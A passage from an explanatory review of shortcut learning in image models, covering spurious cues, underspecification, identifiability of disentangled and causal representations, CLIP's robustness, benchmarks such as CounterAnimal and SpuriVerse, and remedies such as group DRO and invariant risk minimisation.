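One of their datasets contained photographs of skin lesions, with coloured patches beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. For the test, the researchers inserted patches beside malignant lesions. Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-18 raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 71% and set 80% of that layer's weights to zero. But the average score of the neurons still in use barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. In a vision transformer, accuracy rose from 16% to 76% and the score did not drop.

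Le and colleagues conclude that retraining changes how neurons work together without eliminating what the network learned about the cue. Even so, the network may no longer rely on the cue. If one neuron responds to bird plus background and another to background alone, subtracting the second from the first leaves the bird. The last layer would then need the background neuron to ignore the background. The scores also show where in the image a neuron responds, but not what it detects there.

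Removing the neurons altogether can make the network less accurate. When the researchers cut the connections that seemed to encode the patches, accuracy on malignant lesions without patches fell from 57% to about 49%, apparently because those connections had also carried information about the disease.

### Is there a barrier between the two solutions?

Another way to check whether a network is trapped is to look at the weights between a solution that uses the shortcut and one that does not. If every route between them passes through high-loss weights, gradient descent would have trouble getting from one to the other. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) looked for such barriers.

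They added a small box to photographs from ten classes, with the position of the box indicating the class. One ResNet-18 learned from images with the box and relied on it, and another learned from images without it. Between their weights, θ₁ and θ₂, the straight path is

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t going from 0 to 1

The loss rose along this path, even after the researchers reordered the neurons of one network to match the other. But they easily found curved paths with low loss throughout, so a network's weights can move away from the shortcut solution without the loss becoming high.

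Even if a low-loss path connects two solutions, training may not follow it. If the loss is equally low all along the path, the gradient does not push the network from one end to the other. Only data on which the two solutions have different losses can provide that push.

Lubana and colleagues also argue that ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on a new dataset, can leave a shortcut in place. They show that a barrier on the straight path between two networks implies that the networks respond differently to interventions on the cues. A fine-tuned network usually has no such barrier between it and its starting point. This is consistent with fine-tuning preserving the shortcut but doesn't prove it, because two networks without a barrier could still use different cues.

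The two-weight model suggests a simpler reason why fine-tuning might fail. Suppose training stopped at a margin of 5, with the shortcut contributing 4.5 and the core feature 0.5. Fine-tuning on images without the shortcut doesn't change the shortcut's weight, because a weight gets no training signal when its feature is absent. The core feature's weight has to grow until that feature contributes more than the shortcut, and its training signal weakens as it grows. On images with the shortcut reversed, both weights change together and the signal is strong. By this calculation, fine-tuning takes about 185 times as long with the shortcut absent as with it reversed. Images without the shortcut may therefore be much less useful than images that contradict it.

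### In what sense is it a trap?

There is little evidence that shortcuts trap networks in the sense of holding them at a poor optimum, with a barrier blocking a better one. Networks that use shortcuts often fit their training data almost perfectly, so there may be no meaningfully lower loss to reach. The closest example comes from Shah and colleagues, who trained networks on artificial data. The networks stuck to a simple feature that was right 95% of the time, although other features were always right. Even this result doesn't show that a barrier was responsible.

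The word "trap" fits better if it means a stable preference for the shortcut. In Waterbirds, a large network can memorise the exceptions, after which further training on the same images does little to change the preference. Training a new last layer on a small balanced set of images is often enough to change it, but building that set requires knowing the cue in advance.

When the training images contain no exceptions to the shortcut, as with the stars and moons, the labels contain no evidence against it, so neither more training nor a better optimiser can find any. A network might still rely on the core feature because of its architecture or pretraining, but the training images would not be the reason.

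## Can labelled still images reveal the underlying factors at all?

Waterbirds contains images that contradict the background cue, even if training makes poor use of them. Some collections contain no such images. For example, a collection might show cows only on grass and camels only on sand.

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 500 images, labelled "cow" | no images |
| Camel | no images | 500 images, labelled "camel" |

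The label could refer to the animal, the background or some mixture of the two. Two combinations of animal and background have no images, and each way of labelling them gives a different rule.

| Answer "cow" when | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|
| the animal is a cow | cow | camel |
| the background is grass | camel | cow |
| both are true | camel | camel |
| either is true | cow | cow |

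All four rules give the right label for every image in the collection, as shape and location did for the stars and moons. The right rule is therefore not identifiable, which means that no learner could work it out from images like these alone, however many it had. A labelled cow on sand would eliminate two of the rules, and a labelled camel on grass would then leave only one.

Waterbirds includes images of both waterbirds and landbirds on both water and land backgrounds, so the labels show that the background doesn't determine the class. If a network relies on the background anyway, the problem is its training, not a lack of information in the dataset.

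Even large image collections are missing some combinations of factor values. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Ten factors with five values each have almost 9.8 million combinations, so a learner has to make assumptions about most of them.

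### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on an in-distribution test. Those models may behave very differently on other data.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Data from the first weeks fit both equally well, but in the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 5%.

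D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the spurious cue improves accuracy on the training distribution. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider cancerous, and they may know things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate rule for such photographs has to use the ink. The cows and camels, by contrast, are a case of underspecification. The animal alone is enough for perfect accuracy, but a rule based on the background fits the training data equally well.

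To test for underspecification, the researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. Their accuracy on the test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but the standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of those images. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

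The ordinary test therefore leaves some of a network's behaviour undetermined. But average accuracy on the pixelated images was only 19.7%, so most of the drop in accuracy was common to all 50 networks. When many models fit the data, training favours some of them, as the experiments on availability also suggest. Changing the seed produces only a few of the models that would fit, and D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test conservative.

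### Why unlabelled images do not separate the factors

A network might be able to learn the factors first and connect them to labels later. If one number in its internal representation stood for the animal and another for the background, a single labelled image of a cow on sand could show which of the two the label referred to. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each factor has its own number or group of numbers.

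Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled images alone cannot guarantee that a model will find the underlying factors. Any set of two or more independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways into new independent factors that account for the images equally well.

Suppose that images vary only in an object's size, a, and its brightness, b. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent. Now define

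u = (a + b)/√2

v = (a − b)/√2

These mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A program that draws images from a and b can be replaced by one that takes u and v, converts them back to a and b, and draws the same images with the same frequencies. But changing the size alone changes both u and v, so a representation that separates a from b mixes u with v, and one that separates u from v mixes a with b. The images don't show which pair is the real one.

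The theorem doesn't depend on the bell curve, which just makes the algebra easier. Factors with other continuous distributions can be stretched into bell curves, mixed in the same way and stretched back. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the result holds even with infinitely many images, so more data doesn't help. Class labels give information about the factor they name, but the other factors can still be mixed with one another.

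The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible source of images, but real images may have extra structure that a suitable method could use. Locatello and colleagues tested six methods on seven datasets, training over 12,000 models, and found that the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

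In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) show that extra assumptions about how the data arose make it possible to recover the factors, though only up to a small error. Because the guarantee depends on those assumptions, it doesn't contradict the theorem. They used a plain autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them, and then applied independent component analysis, a standard method for unmixing independent signals. This separated the factors as well as any earlier method on artificial benchmarks.

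### Pairs in which little changes

Two related images can provide information that separate images lack. If an object grows larger from one image to the next while its brightness stays the same, a changes and b doesn't, but u and v both change. A learner that favours descriptions in which few numbers change would therefore select a and b.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that pairs of images can be enough to separate the underlying factors. The two images in each pair share some factors, and the rest take new, independent values. The learner needs to know how many factors changed, but not which ones. Given unlimited pairs, any model of the assumed kind that reproduces them exactly must separate the factors, though it may not recover their original order or scale.

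The theorem also requires enough variety in which factors change. For each factor, there must be two kinds of pair that both leave it unchanged and have no other unchanged factor in common. If the animal and the background always change or stay the same together, no two kinds of pair can isolate either one.

A moving observer could meet part of this requirement. Locatello and colleagues give the example of a camera recording a robot arm, where some joint angles change between two nearby frames and others don't. A camera pointed at a cow might also record the same meadow after the cow has left. However, when the observer steps forward, the apparent size and position of everything in view change, and the new values are close to the old ones rather than independent of them. In practice, the researchers estimated the number of changed factors from the data. This worked reliably on five datasets,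 but the researchers had constructed the pairs to fit the theory.

### How things change over time

Video also shows how large each change is. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, measured over 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects in YouTube videos and footage from a driving dataset. Most changes were small, with occasional large jumps. They modelled the probability of changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ in two factors as proportional to

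exp(−λ(|Δ₁|^α + |Δ₂|^α))

λ sets the typical size of a change, and a smaller α means more small changes and more large jumps. If α is 2, the changes follow a bell curve, and mixing the factors as before leaves the sum of squares the same, so both descriptions fit the video equally well. If α is 1, the sum is of absolute changes. A change of 1 in size alone then adds 1 to the sum, but the same change described by u and v is about 0.71 in each, or 1.41 in total. The smaller sum means that the observed change is more probable under the true factors. In the videos, α was about 0.5.

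Klindt and colleagues prove that a model with the right α and λ recovers the factors, apart from their order and sign, if α is below 2 and the factors change independently. An α below 2 seems realistic for a moving observer, at least for the positions and sizes they measured. Independent change seems less realistic, since they found that movement typically affects both position and apparent size. An animal's species doesn't change during a video, so a learner can't separate it from other factors by watching it change.

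### Interventions

An observer that can act can also learn from interventions, which set a factor from outside, whatever its usual causes. Someone who puts a toy cow on sand breaks the link between cows and grass and fills one of the empty cells in the table. The field of causal representation learning studies when interventions allow a learner to recover the factors and the causal relations among them from only images or other raw measurements.

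A perfect intervention cuts a factor off from all its usual causes. According to the overview in *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), one perfect intervention per factor is enough to reveal the factors when causes combine linearly and the data are a linear mixture of the factors. In the worst case, that many are also necessary. Some other results don't require the learner to know which factor each intervention changed.

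Newer results require fewer or less precise interventions. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that, under its model, the number of different environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, if each environment can change several factors at once. So few might be enough because each factor could have its own pattern of environments that change it. Ten environments allow 1,024 such patterns, enough for each of 1,000 factors to have a different one.

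*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) requires only that the causal mechanisms differ sufficiently between environments while the way factors produce the data stays the same. Nobody has to intervene on single factors, but the result is weaker, because each recovered variable may still be mixed with some of its direct causes.

How much a learner can recover depends on the kind of intervention. A hard intervention cuts a factor off from its causes, while a soft one only changes how the factor responds to them. For linear mixtures, *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) reports that unknown interventions on several factors at once can identify each factor if they are hard. If they are soft, a factor may remain mixed with its direct and indirect causes.

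A robot can come fairly close to a perfect intervention on the position of a cup, and it has a record of what it tried to move. It can't change the species of an animal or the weather. A system learning from a camera that moves without touching anything can control only the viewpoint, and has to treat people's actions as interventions with unknown targets. Visiting different places might provide the varied environments that the 2026 results require, but someone would have to test whether the causes differ enough between those places.

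Recovering the factors isn't always enough to predict the results of an action. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a case in which identifiability holds but the causal model incorrectly predicts the effects of interventions.

The methods also perform much worse than the theorems might suggest. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested them in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, using an optical experiment in which the researchers set the true factors. None of the selected methods consistently recovered the factors, and most failed even on a simpler synthetic version. The synthetic failures can't be due to the complications of real measurements, so they point to the methods or their implementations.

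*CausalVerse* (2025) tested methods on realistic simulations that violated some of their assumptions. In three physical scenes, the numbers learned by a contrastive method, which learns by comparing examples, together accounted for about 97% of the variation in the factors. But the average correlation between single numbers and single factors was only 0.43. The method was designed to recover groups of factors rather than single ones. The difference matters for shortcuts because a group that contains both animal and background doesn't separate them.

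### When the factors are correlated

The impossibility theorem assumes independent factors, and correlation can make the factors even harder to separate. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of foot length and height. A model that gives each its own independent number will generate tall people with tiny feet as often as tall people with large feet, which doesn't match the data. The paper proves that a model assuming independent factors can fit correlated data perfectly only if its representation is entangled.

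They trained thousands of models on images in which two factors were correlated. In one set of simple 3D scenes, they linked an object's size to the camera angle and measured how hard it was to separate the two in the learned representation. The entanglement score was 0.38 with the strongest correlation and 0.08 with none. The effect was much smaller on two other datasets, where the scores were 0.17 with the strongest correlation and 0.11 with none, and 0.20 and 0.16 respectively.

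Just 100 labelled examples reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Pairs of images that differed in one factor also helped, and often produced perfect disentanglement, even though the pairs never broke the correlation. When the object's size changed, it stayed within the usual range for that camera angle. So a learner may be able to separate two factors without seeing their rare combinations, provided each can vary a little while the other stays fixed. This would not work if the correlation were perfect, because neither factor could change without the other.

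### Do separated factors help with new combinations?

Even a disentangled representation helps against shortcuts only if it still works when familiar factors occur in unfamiliar combinations. The guarantees above don't ensure this because, as Schott and colleagues note, they apply to the training distribution and may fail on a different one.

Schott and colleagues tested this by training over 2,000 models, using 17 approaches, to predict the factors behind an image. Some tests used new combinations of familiar values, such as small squares and large hearts after training on large squares and small hearts. Others used values between or beyond those seen in training. Performance usually fell, and the drop was largest for real photographs of objects on a robotic finger. Methods designed to separate factors did no better than the others and generally did worse than networks trained directly with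 labels for every factor.

But among the models designed to separate factors, more disentangled ones tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.63. Given a perfectly disentangled description of the test images, a trained readout predicted the factors almost perfectly. This suggests that disentanglement would help if it held on unfamiliar images, although reading out the factors is easy once they are separate.

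Results were less encouraging when Montero et al. (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained models to reconstruct or generate images. As *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) explains, highly disentangled models succeeded when training left out a single combination of all the factors. They failed when it left out every image that combined certain values of some factors, such as all squares on the right-hand side. Supplying the correct factors directly didn't help. These findings are compatible with those of Schott and colleagues, whose models only had to read the factors out, while Montero et al.'s had to draw combinations they had never seen.

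*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship between disentanglement and combinatorial generalisation as unclear, and identifies interacting factors as the hard case. Animals and backgrounds can interact. For example, long grass hides a cow's legs, so a network trained only on images of cows in long grass has no examples of the legs it would need to recognise on a beach.

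## Do larger and more varied image collections solve the problem?

The obvious remedy for a collection that shows cows only on grass is to add photographs of cows in other places. The web has plenty of these, so a very large collection could include many combinations of object and setting that a small one lacks.

Size and variety help in different ways. Suppose one cow photograph in 1,000 shows a beach. A collection with 10,000 cow photographs then has about ten exceptions to the rule that cows stand on grass, and one with 10 million has about 10,000. A model can memorise ten exceptions much more easily than 10,000, so size alone might help. But the exceptions are still 0.1% of the cow photographs, so failing on them adds no more to the average loss than before. Raising that share requires photographs from different sources.

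### Where CLIP's advantage comes from

The best-known evidence that scale helps comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give each image a high similarity to its own caption and a low similarity to other captions. It can classify a photograph without being trained on the classes. A user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and chooses the one most similar to the image.

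Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, compare CLIP models with networks trained on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure, most ImageNet-trained networks lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP models also lose less accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions, and household objects photographed against random backgrounds.

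A model that is better on ImageNet usually does better on the shifted tests too, so the researchers used a measure that allows for this. They fitted a curve β that predicts an ImageNet-trained model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on the ordinary one. For a new model f,

effective robustness = accuracy of f on the shifted test − β(accuracy of f on the ordinary test)

If ImageNet models with 75% accuracy typically fall to 63%, a new model that falls from 75% to 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on a random subset of the same data lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. More images of the same kind are therefore unlikely to explain CLIP's advantage.

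The other possible explanations for the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP were the captions, the wording of the class descriptions, the loss function, and the kind of images in the training set. To test the captions, the researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one network on these images with the text and another on the same images with class labels. The two networks had about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to CLIP's.

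They also removed most of the language from training on YFCC, the Flickr collection. They first trained a network on 15 million images without text, by matching altered copies of the same picture, and then trained it to classify the 11% of images whose captions contained exactly one class name. This network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Changing the class descriptions or using similar loss functions on ImageNet didn't produce the advantage either.

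Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training images, and that captions help mainly by making it easy to assemble a varied collection. The experiments support this well, but they don't show which properties of the images matter. CLIP might have learned more general rules from varied photographs, or its training data might have included images like those in the tests.

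### Drawings in the training data

Researchers first checked whether CLIP succeeds because its training data contains near-copies of the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes removing images from LAION until the rest were no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's training images are. Trained on the remaining images, CLIP lost 11% of its original accuracy on sketches and 6% on renditions, so near-copies explain only a small part of its success.

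But removing copies of particular sketches leaves other sketches in the dataset. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled thousands of images by hand as natural or as renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. With strict classifier settings, they found that renditions made up at least 7.9% of a LAION subset of 200 million images (about 16 million) and at least 0.4% of ImageNet (about 5,000). Even after the earlier study's removals, at least 6.4% of the LAION images were renditions.

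The researchers then trained CLIP on 57 million LAION images that the classifiers had identified as natural. This model did markedly worse on renditions than CLIP trained on the usual mixture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues infer that much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to drawings came from training on drawings.

This changes what to expect from larger image collections, although it matters less to someone who only wants a program that recognises drawings, since CLIP does that. A varied collection can make an out-of-distribution test closer to an in-distribution one, but the benefit may not extend to kinds of image the collection lacks. Drawings also mainly test whether a network depends on natural texture, so a good score on them is weak evidence about whether it depends on backgrounds.

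### Whose mistakes does a benchmark contain?

A test set can also make one model look better than an equally accurate one if its makers chose images that the other model misclassified. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Suppose two models each misclassify 20% of photographs, and their mistakes are independent. The first model would score 0% on a test made only from its own mistakes, while the second would score 80%. A test made only from the second model's mistakes would reverse the scores.

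If a benchmark breaks the spurious correlations in ImageNet, a model trained on web images may pass because it never learned those shortcuts, even if it relies on others.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, therefore built a test around CLIP's mistakes. They collected recent animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, discarded unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a small CLIP model on the photographs and kept the kinds of animal for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each kind, they put photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate into an "easy" group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate into a "hard" group. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 13,100 photographs of 45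 kinds of animal.

The model used for the selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures in the sky and 41.8% of those in trees. The selection partly caused these gaps, so results for other models are more informative. In the table, B, L and bigG are increasingly large versions of the vision transformer, and the number after the slash is the width of the image patches in pixels.

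| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, B/16 | LAION, 400 million images | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 |
| CLIP, B/16 | LAION, 2 billion images | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 |
| CLIP, L/14 | LAION, 2 billion images | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 |
| CLIP, bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion images | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 |
| CLIP, L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion filtered images | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
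| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.44% | 66.07% | 15.37 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

Training on five times as many LAION images reduced the drop by less than a point. Even that improvement should have been exaggerated, because Wang and colleagues chose the photographs using a model trained on the smaller LAION set. The drop was smaller for larger models and for models trained on more carefully filtered data. Training on 1 billion DataComp images gave a much better result than training a model of the same size on 2 billion LAION images.

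Wang and colleagues also report that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP on this test. But they chose the photographs by a CLIP model's mistakes, which biases the comparison against CLIP, just as the benchmarks they criticise are biased against ImageNet models. Even so, the advantage isn't uniform, since ResNet-50 has almost the same accuracy in both groups as the L/14 CLIP model trained on 2 billion LAION images. CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP models share weaknesses, but not that ImageNet is a safer training set.

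### Is the background to blame?

The photographs in the two groups differ in more than background. For example, a vulture usually has its wings spread in the sky but not in a tree. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes many of the errors to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture, and confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes a method that uses masks to separate the animal from its surroundings. This method hardly changed the gaps of about 10% and 6% for two strong CLIP models, so reliance on the background can't be the whole explanation.

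The Waterbirds dataset avoids the problem of pose because the same kinds of cut-out bird are pasted onto both water and land backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, compared with 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. So CLIP does use backgrounds, though it remains unclear how much of the CounterAnimal gap they cause.

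There is also no obvious reason why captions should prevent this. If most pictures with "polar bear" in the caption contain snow, detecting snow helps a model match images with captions. Wang and colleagues analyze a simplified CLIP with linear encoders, one core feature and one spurious feature. They prove that when the spurious feature is strong and nearly always agrees with the label, the model makes many errors on images where the two disagree.

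Researchers tested whether CLIP's loss protects against spurious correlations by fine-tuning CLIP models on objects from nine classes. In 80% of the training images, the object appeared against a background colour assigned to its class. CLIP's loss gave no meaningful protection compared with ordinary classification training. Naming the background colour in the captions didn't help either, although one might expect it to help the model separate the colour from the object.

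### Traces of the camera

Web collections also contain cues that people don't see. The dataset-classification experiments suggested that networks can detect how an image was captured and processed. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) investigated when traces of capture and processing affect recognition.

Among about 40 million LAION images with camera records, photographs captioned as football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and exposure times differed between photographs of birds and kitchens. Researchers trained a CLIP model on each of three subsets of 6.4 million images, in which the link between camera settings and topics was naturally strong, artificially strengthened or weakened. The stronger the link, the more camera differences interfered with recognition, and the worse the model recognised objects overall. The subsets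 were the same size, so the difference must come from their composition.

To measure such interference, Stojnić and colleagues classified each test image by the labels of the most similar images in a reference set. In one condition, the reference images of the correct class had the same JPEG compression as the test image, and all other classes had a different compression. In the other condition, they reversed this. The measure is

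distraction = |accuracy when the correct class matches − accuracy when the other classes match|

An encoder that ignored compression would score zero. A ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet scored 2.7 points for compression and 4.2 for resizing, so the effect is usually modest. It becomes serious when processing is closely linked to the classes in the training data. The researchers recompressed ImageNet so that every class had its own JPEG settings. A network trained on these images clearly separated images with different compression but almost completely mixed together images from two classes.

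A larger collection can make the problem worse. The link between compression and class was stronger in ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, than in the usual 1,000-class version (0.067 against 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). Networks trained on the larger set encoded more traces and were more easily distracted by them. Small differences in how the networks were trained might have contributed to this.

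Among widely used encoders, caption-trained models such as CLIP and SigLIP, and a ConvNeXt trained with labels, were the most sensitive. DINOv2, which learned without labels or captions, was among the least sensitive, probably partly because its training images were edited with colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey. When Stojnić and colleagues added the same edits to the training of a ResNet-50, distraction fell to 1.4 points for compression and 1.8 for resizing. Ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, and accuracy on sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%.

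### Models that answer questions about images

Large vision-language models take an image and a question as input and answer in words. They are trained on even more varied data than CLIP, and usually not for one particular classification task, so it is harder to know which shortcuts to test for.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse*, by Yang, Lee and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025), started from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks. GPT-4o then proposed spurious cues that might explain the errors, and two researchers reviewed the proposals and accepted 194. In one example, an umbrella could mislead a model into answering that the weather is rainy when the sun is visibly shining.

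For each accepted question, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 questions. The table shows results for some of the 15 models they tested.

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
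|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o's score on the original images is low by design, since they were all chosen from its mistakes. The other models also scored below chance, as expected if the same cue led them to the same wrong answer. But these questions may also be harder in other ways, in which case the gap from ordinary questions overstates the effect of the cue. The 124 questions are only about 0.2% of the original pool. The strict selection must have missed some cases, but the scores only measure how models handle these cues and can't show how often models encounter them.

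Telling GPT-4o to look out for spurious features raised its accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images containing some of the cues and tested it on questions with other cues, its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%.

The researchers suggest that the model learned to attend to the whole scene, and that some of its earlier accuracy on ordinary questions had come from shortcuts. But the model could instead have learned to avoid tempting answers, because the most tempting answer was wrong in every fine-tuning example. That strategy would also work on questions with new cues and fail on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer is often right. Mixing ordinary questions into the training reduced the drop in accuracy on them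 to 6.7 points, but accuracy on the questions with new cues then reached only 64.8%.

The newest models in this comparison, including o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from the first half of 2025. Their developers have since released several stronger generations, so these scores do not measure how well the models of late 2026 perform.

### What scale weakens, keeps and adds

Scale helps most with correlations that are peculiar to one collection. In ImageNet, feeders appear only with hummingbirds, but the web has many pictures of feeders without hummingbirds. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP models on 50 of the spurious cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in ImageNet, along with newly discovered ones. CLIP models were less affected by these cues than linear classifiers were, and larger CLIP models were less affected than smaller ones. This remedy requires sources that differ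 from one another, which are harder to get for robot recordings because the recordings are much less varied than web images.

Correlations that exist in the world, or in what people choose to photograph, are more persistent. Polar bears are usually on snow, and a billion more photographs taken in the usual way won't change that. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much accuracy 89 models lost in each class on images with few of the usual spurious cues. The average correlation between two models' losses was 0.69, so different models tend to have trouble with the same classes. Larger models and better filtering can reduce the damage, as CounterAnimal suggests, but they don't remove it.

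Captions bring new problems. *From What to How* reports that CLIP did much worse than linear classifiers when a class name was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when the image contained misleading text. Reading text in images helps a model match web pictures to their captions, which often repeat the words on a sign or label. It doesn't help a classifier trained on numbered categories in the same way.

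Adapting a model to a narrower dataset can also undo some of the benefit of scale. *Spuriosity Rankings* kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and trained a new last layer on ImageNet, and the model's effective robustness fell significantly. The encoder kept what it had learned from the web, but the new layer learned from ImageNet which features to use.

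## Do different training methods on the same images solve it?

More varied images help, but a hospital with 1,000 scans cannot collect a million more. A developer can instead change how the network learns from the existing images. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, which differ mainly in what the developer must supply besides the images and class labels.

| What the developer supplies | Method | How it works |
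|---|---|---|
| The value of the cue for each image | Rebalancing, group DRO | Gives more influence to groups in which the cue misleads |
| Several environments | Invariant risk minimisation | Looks for features that predict the label equally well in all of them |
| The kind of cue, and a way to edit it | Targeted augmentation | Changes the cue at random in the training images |
| Nothing about the cue | Error-based reweighting | Treats a first network's mistakes as likely exceptions |
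| Nothing about the cue | Generative classifiers | Models the whole image for each class |

### With a label for the cue

If every image has a label for the cue, the developer can break the correlation directly by rebalancing the data. This means discarding images from the larger groups, sampling the rare groups more often, or giving their images more weight in the loss.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, changes the objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, while group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

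minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

L_g is the average loss in group g. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.1 on 95 ordinary images and 2.0 on 5 exceptions, and another has a loss of 0.3 on both. The first set has the lower average loss, 0.195 compared with 0.3, so it scores better under ordinary training. But its worst-group loss is 2.0, while the second set's is 0.3, so the second scores better under group DRO.

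In practice, the algorithm trains on all the groups and gradually increases the weight of those with high losses. A large network can still memorise the minority groups, which brings even the worst group's training loss close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues countered this with strong weight decay and early stopping (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a tunable constant. In Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the smaller group gets priority when their losses are similar.

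*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reports a worst-group accuracy of 84.8% for group DRO on Waterbirds. The original network scored 60.0% with ordinary training, though the set-ups may differ in other ways. Simple resampling reached 85.6% and reweighting 86.7%, so the benefit seems to come mostly from having the group labels and less from the training objective.

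### With several environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, doesn't require a label for the cue. The developer divides the images into environments that produce data in different ways, such as hospitals or camera sites. IRM then looks for a representation Φ for which one classifier w is the best possible in every environment:

minimise Σ L_e(w∘Φ), where w minimises L_e(w∘Φ) in each environment e

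If 95% of cow photographs from one country show grass but only 70% of those from another do, the best weight for grass differs between the countries. A representation that includes grass therefore fails the condition, but a representation of the cow's shape can pass.

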